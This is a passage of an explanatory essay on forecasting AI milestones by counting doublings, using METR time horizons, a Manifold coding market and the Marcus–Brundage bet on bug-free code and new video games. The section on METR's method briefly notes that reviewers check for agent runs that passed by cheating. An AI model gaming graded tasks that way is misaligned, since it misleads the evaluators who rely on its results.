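# Forecasting AI Milestones by Counting Doublings: Unfamiliar Video Games and Large Bug-Free Codebases

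## How the method works, with a first example

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when a system will first reach a milestone, such as writing a large program without bugs or mastering a video game it has never seen. One common method is to count doublings. The forecaster measures AI's current performance, works out how many times it must double to reach the milestone, and multiplies that number by the time one doubling takes.

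An early example of such a forecast is from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the growth of computing power forward until it matched his estimate for the human brain, and so predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to *Moore's Law*, a wiki page based on the blog Astral Codex Ten, computing power reached his 2010 figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then. The trend had held, so his mistake was the link he assumed between computing power and intelligence.

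### The formula

The whole method fits in two lines:

doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ present level)

date = today + doublings needed × doubling time

The doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. The number of doublings from 1 to x is log₂(x), the base-2 logarithm of x. For example, log₂(8) is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and log₂(10) is about 3.3. On a calculator without a base-2 key, ln(x) ÷ ln(2) gives the same answer.

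If the estimate of the present level is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, however far off the target is. The same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait. The doubling time therefore matters most for a distant target, but an error in the present level can matter more for a near one.

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If L₀ is the level today and d is the doubling time, the level after a time t is L₀ × 2^(t/d). The base-2 logarithm of that level is log₂(L₀) + t/d, which is a straight line in t with slope 1/d. This is why charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced. Extending the straight line on such a chart gives the same forecast as the formula. Continuing a fitted trend beyond its data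 in this way is called extrapolation.

The best-known line of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Understanding it requires three terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The programmer Simon Willison calls this the "tools in a loop" definition. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

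Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, at 2 seconds and that of its o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. This growth is easier to see in doublings, because on an ordinary axis tall enough for o3 the early models would all lie along the bottom. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. The line that Kwa and colleagues fitted through all their models gives a slightly slower doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, because o3 lies above the long-run trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later figures, points out that a seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year. A change of pace appears as a bend on a logarithmic chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer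 for general readers, places a bend in 2024, after which the doubling time may be as short as 3.5 months.

### A market on 2,000 lines of code

In December 2024 Logan Zoellner, who works with language models every day, opened a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, mostly with play money, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able …* (2024) was about whether a model could write a "sophisticated" program of at least 2,000 lines from a plain-English design document of no more than 3,000 words. The program needed several user interfaces, a database and concurrent threads, and it had to combine the output of several cutting-edge AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old. A model counted as widely available if Zoellner could access it for less than about $50. The model had to work without help.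 It could make any number of attempts, but it had to identify the successful one itself.

In a status update posted some time between 8 April and 21 July 2025, Zoellner judged Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model available. It could "write ~250 lines of code consistently", but beyond that it made basic syntax errors, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes it had already fixed. Its performance dropped so sharply that he doubted even a very careful prompt would get him past 500 lines. He put the goal "~3 doublings away". He recalled that GPT-4 had managed about 50 lines at release and GPT-3.5-turbo barely a line or two, but wished he had kept better track.

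His count of three doublings is right, since 2,000 ÷ 250 = 8 and log₂(8) = 3. He also described this position as 10% of the way there, which is roughly correct on a linear scale (250 ÷ 2,000 = 12.5%). On a logarithmic scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 44% of the way from GPT-4's 50 lines to 2,000, having covered 2.3 of the 5.3 doublings.

Zoellner gave neither a doubling time nor a date, but both can be calculated from his figures. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 24 months later, in March 2025. Going from 50 lines to 250 is a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, so each doubling took about 10 months. Three more doublings, to 2,000 lines, would take 31 months and end in October 2027, almost two years after the market's deadline. A linear trend through the same two points would add 100 lines a year and reach 2,000 in 2042. The fifteen-year difference comes entirely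 from the assumption of exponential growth, which two data points are too few to test.

With METR's doubling time of seven months instead of ten, the three doublings take 21 months and finish around the end of 2026. However, METR measures the length of tasks, and lines of code may not grow at the same pace. To meet the deadline of 31 December 2025, the line count would have had to double about every three months from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

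The forecast is sensitive to Zoellner's vaguest recollection, an offhand remark about GPT-3.5. If that model wrote two lines, and we date it to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, then reaching 250 lines took seven doublings in 28 months, or four months per doubling. This moves the forecast to March 2026, nineteen months earlier.

A copy of the market page from 8 April 2025, before the status update, shows a price of 53% for success. By 6 December the price had fallen to 12%. Traders were betting on Zoellner's verdict, which depended on how he interpreted a long list of requirements as well as on what the models could do.

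### One reply or a loop

Zoellner had measured how much working code a model wrote in reply to one prompt, but his rules also allowed the model to run code and browse the web. In a later comment he said that a framework built around language models would probably be allowed too. Such an agent can write part of a program, run it, read the error message and fix what failed, so it doesn't have to get 2,000 lines right at the first attempt. A limit of 250 lines per reply then restricts the size of each step, but the finished program can be much longer.

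Evidence of this appeared in the market's comments before the status update was posted. A trader called qumeric reported having produced projects of around 1,000 lines in one go, using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models, and also OpenAI's Deep Research. This is weak evidence because it is one person's estimate, for projects that may have met few of Zoellner's requirements. Zoellner invited qumeric to submit a prompt that worked, and added that with every new model he still needed hours of back-and-forth to get something acceptable. Still, if 1,000 lines was the true starting level, the target was one doubling away instead of three. The table gives the date on which each combination reaches 2,000 lines, counted from March 2025. The fastest column uses the doubling time of roughly 3.5 months that Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify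 SWE tasks* gives for METR's time horizon in 2025.

| Starting level | 10.3-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lines, in one reply | October 2027 | December 2026 | February 2026 |
| 1,000 lines, with an agent | February 2026 | October 2025 | July 2025 |

Switching from a single reply to a loop adds two doublings here, or between seven and 21 months. The benefit of a loop also grew as the models improved. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed agent runs by cause and found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. The samples are not matched, since o1 failed on harder tasks. Noticing a mistake and trying something else helps far more in a loop than in a single reply, so counting lines per reply largely misses this ability. By 2026 Redwood Research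 was describing agents that often completed very large software tasks, as long as the results were easy and inexpensive to check.

### What the sum takes for granted

The arithmetic in the example is simple and undisputed, but the resulting date is only as reliable as four assumptions: that the target is clear, the starting point is well measured, growth stays steady, and the way the model is used doesn't change.

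The market's target was also unclear. Its title and list of requirements gave it as 2,000 lines, but a later note on the page, summarising one of Zoellner's comments, gave it as 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one doubling short of 500. A line count doesn't capture everything people mean by programming, either. Another Manifold question, *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, described an AI that edits a codebase, writes tests, submits its changes and discusses them with managers. It resolved NO on 6 January 2026. The reviewer who scored the year's forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* rejected the number of lines as a relevant metric. The wager between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage has a similar problem, because its 10,000-line task requires "bug-free" code, which is hard to score.

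Zoellner's starting level was a working impression, but careful measurements can be wrong too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the seven-month pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of the title that measuring those capabilities is becoming harder.

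The choice of starting point can reverse the forecast. After language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* gave a calculation that would have predicted it. It started from o3, whose 80% time horizon was 20 minutes. Nine months of progress at three months per doubling gave three doublings, which raised the horizon to 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. One reader suspected that the numbers had been chosen after the event. Another used the same doubling time but started from Google's Deep Think system, which had scored 50% on the American olympiad in May. This reader assumed that a score of 80% would require two more doublings and calculated that there had been time for only two-thirds of one, so gold was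 not yet due.

Forecasters have sometimes assumed too slow a rate of growth and sometimes too fast a one. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a 50% time horizon of about five hours, which would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year at the historical doubling rate. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the pace had quickened. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next Claude model's time horizon had already been measured at about 12 hours. If that figure is right, more than half of the doublings she had expected in a year happened within weeks, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

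We can also work backwards from a forecast date to the doubling time it implies. In *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, LordNPython (2023) asked the forecasting site Metaculus about working programs of 50,000 lines or more, and the community forecast July 2026. Starting from GPT-4's 50 lines, that date implies ten doublings in 40 months, or one every four months. Zoellner's recollection of GPT-4 implies one every ten months. Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so its outcome can't be used to check either rate.

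The assumption about how people use the model is the easiest to overlook, because the unit stays the same when that use changes. Going from 50 lines of code with GPT-4 in 2023 to 1,000 with an agent in 2025 suggests a doubling time of about five and a half months. Part of that growth came from better models and part from letting a model run its own code, a change that people can make only once.

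## Step one: define the target so that it can be scored

A milestone should be worded so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has been reached. The wording can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about the technology. For example, a forecasting contest for 2026 included a question about an AI-created hit song, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether a song would count if an AI voice sang a human composition, or if a person pieced it together from AI-made instrument loops. The reader's estimate ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the answer.

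### Where the two targets come from

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus wanted to bet against this but considered the term AGI too vague. His open letter the next day, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (Marcus, 2022), listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029: explain what happens in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a large program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win $100,000 if AI managed at least three.

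Marcus had compiled the list with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Three days after the letter, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that other experts had raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied. Two years later Marcus added to the letter a requirement that a single system perform the three tasks.

Marcus made the bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. The rules allow roughly $1 million of computing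 and ten person-weeks of work for each task, but not the use of ten completely separate systems. The list excludes physical tasks, so cooking is no longer on it.

The game task was not in the 2022 letter. It requires AI to "learn and master the basics of almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, and to "solve original puzzles" in the world of that game. The code task, worded as it was in 2022, requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a specification in ordinary language or in conversation with a non-expert user. Marcus added in brackets, "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." A forecast date for either task is not a forecast date for the bet, because Brundage needs only eight of the ten tasks and can win even if AI fails at both of these.

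### How far apart the readings are

Almost every phrase in these two tasks has an easier and a harder reading, and choosing the harder one makes the forecast date later. A target ten times as strict is 3.3 doublings further away, which adds almost two years at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. The table gives one lenient and one strict reading of each phrase. Apart from the 10,000 lines, which are part of the bet, its numbers are illustrations.

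| Phrase | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reliably" | fails half the time | fails once in 100 attempts | 50 | 5.6 |
| "bug-free" | ten bugs, like a human's version | 0.1 bugs on average | 100 | 6.6 |
| "more than 10,000 lines" | half are comments, blank lines and tests | all are working code | 2 | 1.0 |
| no gluing of libraries | normal use of libraries | AI also writes 90,000 lines of library code | 10 | 3.3 |
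| "almost any" game | fails at half of new games | fails at one in 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| "master the basics" | completes the first half-hour | finishes a 50-hour game | 100 | 6.6 |
| "minutes or hours" | five hours of practice | five minutes of practice | 60 | 5.9 |
| "original puzzles" | five-move puzzles | 40-move puzzles | 8 | 3.0 |

Adding up the last column would be wrong because the rows measure different things, such as failures, lines and minutes, and each may improve at its own pace. Some rows also overlap, since a system that rarely leaves a bug in its programs is therefore more reliable.

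The loosest reading of "reliably" would accept one success in any number of attempts. A reader objected that Marcus and Brundage's bet had no rule about repeatability, so a lucky result could count. Zoellner's rule is stricter because the model must identify its own successful attempt, but it doesn't require every attempt to succeed.

A count of 10,000 lines is a poor measure of difficulty. Another reader of the bet pointed out that a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, is far harder to write than a copy of the blogging site Substack. The reader also thought 10,000 lines of the terse language Prolog could express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of wordy Cobol. This is probably an exaggeration, but a factor of 200 would mean 7.6 doublings from the choice of language alone. A minimum length also rewards padding. In the comments on Manifold's *Will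 an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line …*, a market about restructuring a large codebase, a trader asked whether the result would count if it ended up much shorter than the original, which most programmers would consider an improvement.

Marcus's ban on gluing is harder to interpret, because nearly all modern software uses libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common tasks. A lenient reading excludes only programs that do little more than connect libraries, while the strictest reading requires the AI to write everything itself. If a 10,000-line program normally relies on 90,000 lines of library code, the AI would have to write ten times as much code under the strictest reading.

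The game task depends heavily on what "new" means. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes systems that play one game at a superhuman level but can fail when someone slightly changes its rules or graphics. Such a system clearly doesn't qualify. A language model is a less obvious case, because it may have read guides to a game it has never played. "Original puzzles" could mean the puzzles that come with the game, whose solutions may be online, or ones that the judges invent. The number of moves is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a short puzzle can be harder than a long one.

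In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made two forecasts about games whose targets had fewer gaps, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). The easier one was that AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training for the game and only a generic scaffold (the software that connects the model to the game). The harder one was that AI would win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player with 50 hours of experience, without training on guides to the game and with about as much practice time as the human. Because she had stated the skill level and the permitted help, Cotra could count the first as achieved and the second as not.

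Even so, Cotra's method of comparing practice times is open to dispute. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she considered close to a ten-year-old's time. She argued that comparing computation would be fairer than comparing clock time, and that Claude looked much more efficient by that measure because a child's brain is so much larger. If we count moves instead, the speed of the computer no longer matters. Marcus and Brundage don't say which measure their "minutes or hours" refers to, although the everyday meaning is clock time.

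### What counts as a bug

A bug is a difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. Suppose a shop owner asks for a list of customers in alphabetical order. If the program puts "Zhang" before "Adams", it has a bug. Now suppose it puts "de Vries" after "Zhang" because the programmer sorted all capital letters before all small ones. The request doesn't cover this case, so the shop owner may call it a bug while the programmer calls it a choice. A 10,000-line program involves thousands of such decisions, and no one can describe them all in a few pages of ordinary English.

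The problem is worse when the request is vague. Zoellner's example of a suitable prompt was "write a gatcha game similar to Genshin Impact", a huge commercial game that sells random prizes. When a trader objected that this was impossible in 2,000 lines, Zoellner told him or her to imagine what a skilled engineer could fit into that length. That answer is sensible, but it gives a judge no way to tell a bug from a missing feature. Under the Marcus–Brundage wording, a non-expert user could settle such points in conversation with the AI, and the record of that conversation would become part of the specification.

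Even with a perfect specification, a forecaster can't reach "bug-free" by counting halvings, because a bug count that falls from ten to five to 2.5 and so on never reaches zero. The forecaster has to replace "no bugs" with a probability of having no bugs. If bugs occur independently and a program has m of them on average, the chance that it has none is e^(−m). An average of 0.1 bugs gives a 90% chance of a perfect program. An average of ten, or one per 1,000 lines in a 10,000-line program, gives a chance of about one in 22,000. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that humans can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines either, and at this assumed rate they would almost never do it.

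Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code …* uses Marcus's code task but drops this demand, which the market's creator called "silly" and "untestable". The AI succeeds if its program has no more bugs than a human's. If one program has many small bugs and the other a few serious ones, the creator decides which is better. The creator also ignored the ban on gluing together library code, asking whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to machine instructions. The AI may use libraries as much as human programmers normally do.

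Later clarifications made the target easier still. The AI may ask questions, run tests and submit more than one version, as a hired consultant would. It only has to handle typical projects, such as a website, not highly secure code or an optimising compiler. These choices are reasonable, but together they describe a different milestone, so the market could resolve YES while Marcus's original prediction remained correct. The comparison also shifts over time because human programmers now use AI tools, and a human's version in 2029 may have fewer bugs than one from 2022.

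To apply this standard, the judges need a human-written version of the same program, and they have to search both versions equally hard. Otherwise the version they search harder will appear to have more bugs. They can learn from this comparison which version is better, but not whether either is good.

Testing takes less work. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a passed test doesn't prove that it works on other inputs. If a program passes n tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of those inputs. Passing 3,000 such tests would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, with the same confidence. This only holds for the kinds of input tested, and the remaining bugs are often in rare cases.

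VIBEPASS, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, consists largely of such near misses. Its faulty programs had a median success rate of 71%. Salesforce asked twelve leading models to judge whether a program was correct and to find an input that would make a faulty one fail, and concluded that the models could not do this reliably. Most of the problems were medium or hard ones from programming contests, whose solutions are far shorter than 10,000 lines. A model's assurance that its own program has no bugs would therefore be weak evidence for a judge.

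Another option is to ask whether the maintainers of a real project, who decide which changes go into it, would accept the code. Their review covers things that tests miss, such as whether other programmers can understand the code. But maintainers also reject code for reasons unrelated to bugs. In June 2026 the open-source game engine Godot stopped accepting code written by AI because the project didn't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it (Carpenter, 2026, *Open source game engine Godot will no longer accept AI-authored code contributions*). Under that policy, Godot would reject even a flawless program written by AI. Maintainers also accept code with bugs they haven't noticed.

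The strongest evidence comes from formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The proof covers every input the property refers to, including rare cases that testers overlook, but the property may not cover everything the program should do. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which takes one more line. For a program with menus, payments and user accounts, writing a complete specification could be as hard as writing the code. A forecaster who chooses this standard should list the properties that need proofs, because "formally verified" by itself is as vague as "bug-free".

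### Judges, conditions and deadlines

Marcus and Brundage rely on judges to fill the gaps in their wording. The panel has broad discretion, may consult anyone, and can take months to decide. When a reader asked how an AI should answer questions about films that confuse even human viewers, Marcus replied that machines need not be magic. If he were a judge, he would accept an answer that said the matter was hard to say and gave considerations on both sides. This discretion prevents absurd verdicts, but forecasters must also predict how the judges will decide.

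At the other extreme, a bet's conditions can be almost entirely numerical. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines …*, one condition was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Anyone can check such a score, but it may not capture what the two sides disagree about. Even a condition about the amount of computing power in this bet depended on "a credible estimate".

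The proof task in the Marcus–Brundage bet is somewhere in between. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure, and a footnote now proposes a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The AI has to convert the proofs in all 20, and the papers may only use results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that require limited extra reading. The judges still have the last word, and the reading limit had yet to be announced, but the footnote makes the criteria for success much clearer. Marcus and Brundage added no such footnote for the code task or the game task.

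A target with several conditions also needs a rule for partial success. Cotra ran into this problem with her forecast that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. She called the case ambiguous, although she felt that AI had beaten the forecast in spirit. The investor Nathan Benaich is stricter in his annual State of AI Report, where he scores a forecast on all its conditions, not just the easiest. By that rule, a 12,000-line program with one bug fails the code task. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last prediction in Benaich's 2026 report is simply "AGI 2027", without a definition, so it has no conditions to score.

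Deadlines can be unclear too. Marcus's phrase "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year, a difference of 1.7 doublings at the seven-month pace. The Manifold market's creator chose the end. A similar dispute arose over Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad …*, whose terms required the AI to exist before the contest. One trader thought it fair to test a newer model on the latest problems if it hadn't seen them, but accepted that a strict reading would not allow this. Marcus and Brundage avoid part of the problem by asking whether a task is technically feasible by the end of 2027, even if nobody has attempted it by then. Their judges may have to arrange the attempt themselves.

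### A checklist for a scoreable target

The allowed cost and help are easy to leave out of a target, but they can change it more than any phrase in it. Zoellner's limit for access to a model was about $50, while Marcus and Brundage allow $1 million of computing per task. The second limit is 20,000 times the first, or 14.3 doublings, though the two don't cover quite the same thing. The larger budget pays for many more attempts and much more checking. According to Lee, the definition of AGI used by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, allows the AI to cost at most five times as much as a human. The table uses that limit and gives one possible set of answers for each target.

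| Question | Code task | Game task |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Three programmers acceptable to both sides, who don't know which programs are the AI's | Three experienced players acceptable to both sides, who compare recordings of the AI and of human beginners |
| On which unseen cases? | 20 private specifications, all more recent than the model | 20 unreleased games, a random choice from many genres, with new puzzles by the judges |
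| At what success rate? | 18 of 20 programs have no more bugs than a human's version, with one submission each | In 18 of 20 games, the AI matches a typical beginner after three hours and solves as many of the new puzzles |
| At what cost? | At most five times a programmer's fee | At most five times a game tester's pay for three hours |
| With what help? | Ordinary libraries and a non-expert who answers questions, but no human edits | The same scaffold for every game, with no guides and no game-specific training |

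## Step two: choose a quantity that can double

The forecaster next needs a quantity that measures how far current AI is from the target. Many quantities rise as AI improves, but counting doublings makes sense for only a few.

A usable quantity needs a true zero, because "twice as much" is meaningless without one. For example, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The quantity must also have no ceiling below the target. A doubling should represent about as much progress at one size as at another, or a steady past trend will be a poor guide to the future. The quantity also needs a known link to the target. Moravec's forecast failed on this point, because computing power grew as he expected but intelligence didn't follow.

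Some respected measures of AI progress have no true zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast METR's time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index can cover a broader range of tasks because it isn't tied to an outside unit such as hours, but its scores are harder to interpret. A forecaster can extend the index's trend line but can't use the scores to say that one model is twice as capable as another.

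### Four candidates

Percentage scores are the easiest numbers to find but the least suitable, because a system that scores 60% can't double its score. Failure rates avoid this limit, since a rate of 40% can keep halving, to 20%, 10%, 5% and so on. But when scores approach 100%, many of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions, and an almost perfect score on short tasks is weak evidence of ability on long ones.

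A count of lines has a true zero and no upper limit, and the code target is already stated in lines. But a line isn't a fixed amount of difficulty, even within one language and one kind of program. Suppose a program consists of 100-line parts, and any two parts can interfere with each other. A 1,000-line program has ten parts, which form 45 pairs. A 10,000-line program has 100 parts, which form 4,950 pairs, so it is ten times as long but has 110 times as many pairs that can interfere. Programmers try to keep parts separate, so the real increase is usually smaller.

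Extra length adds hardly any difficulty if the parts are unrelated. METR applies this reasoning to its own unit, treating 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Similarly, 100 unrelated scripts of 100 lines each don't amount to a 10,000-line program.

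For the game target, the obvious quantity is the practice a player needs to reach a given standard, but a trend in practice time would miss the most important kind of progress. Less practice is better, so the forecaster counts halvings. A system that needs 100 hours when the target allows three is 5.1 halvings away. Researchers have often measured practice on old Atari games, using systems that began with no knowledge of any game. But a language model brings knowledge from its training and may play a simple game well at the first attempt. Its practice time is then zero, which no number of halvings from 100 hours can reach.

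Human working time is the best of the four. It has a true zero and no ceiling, and it applies to anything people do, so GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes fit on the same scale. It is weaker on the other two requirements, because a doubling may not mean the same thing at every length and neither target is stated in hours of work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR measures horizons on a fixed collection of tasks, called its task suite, which it has since enlarged to 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

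METR begins by timing skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to complete each task as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful ones. The geometric mean suits ratios. For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are missing most often for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

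An AI agent then attempts every task several times, currently six. A program marks each run as pass or fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. The agent's speed doesn't matter. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each task length:

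p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) shrink by a factor of e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so one doubling of length divides the odds by about 1.8.

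Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, two of each length, six times each. The results in this table are invented.

| Human time | Passes out of 12 | Odds of passing | Natural log of the odds | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 11 | 11 to 1 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 9 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 | 76% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 3 | 1 to 3 | −1.1 | 24% |
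| 17 hours 4 minutes | 1 | 1 to 11 | −2.4 | 9% |

Each length is four times the one before, which is two doublings. From top to bottom, the log of the odds falls by 4.8 over eight doublings, or 0.6 per doubling. METR's method is more exact. It finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. With equal weights, the best values for these results are h = 64 minutes and β = 0.58.

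The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural log of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.58 gives 2.4, so the 80% horizon is 2.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes.

The last column also shows why percentages make poor trends. From bottom to top, it lists an agent's scores on 64-minute tasks as its horizon quadruples at each step, from 4 minutes to 17 hours. The agent improves at a constant rate, but its score nearly triples in the first step, from 9% to 24%, and grows by only about a fifth in the last, from 76% to 91%. A forecaster who saw only the first step and assumed the score would keep growing by the same factor would predict 64% next and then 171%.

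### What the two numbers leave out

METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on the measure's limitations that its 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The horizon comes from a curve with only two adjustable values, so when an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can become flatter and the agent's 80% horizon can fall.

A better agent can also get a shorter 50% horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

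At its 50% horizon, an AI tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. According to METR, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. All of an AI's attempts at a task agreed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than a 50% success rate suggests.

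Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. By this calculation, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, or 3.3 doublings. But Moss finds that the correction moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

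Defining the horizon differently can also change the slope. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the AI's success curve with a human one and defines the horizon as the longest task at which the AI is still more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At those rates, the first would grow about 80-fold in a year and the second 3.4-fold. One reason for such a gap is that when two curves are almost parallel, a small improvement in one can move their crossing point a long way. The faster rate can't be used to forecast a target that requires a fixed success rate, because it measures how soon AI overtakes people, who may fail most of the time.

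### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never fall. Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight-line version did, by all 12 of their accuracy scores.

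The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a five-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. A forecaster who measured the doubling time only while models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes would count several doublings for little progress and expect the next few too soon.

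The corrections have a limited effect on present forecasts, because they mostly affect AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from the period of GPT-4, and barely change the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their model also gives each AI a general ability score, which has no unit of time. Oddly, after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's trend therefore seems to be a good record of rising ability, but it is less reliable as a measure of hours, which a forecaster needs to connect the trend to a target.

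### Errors in the human times

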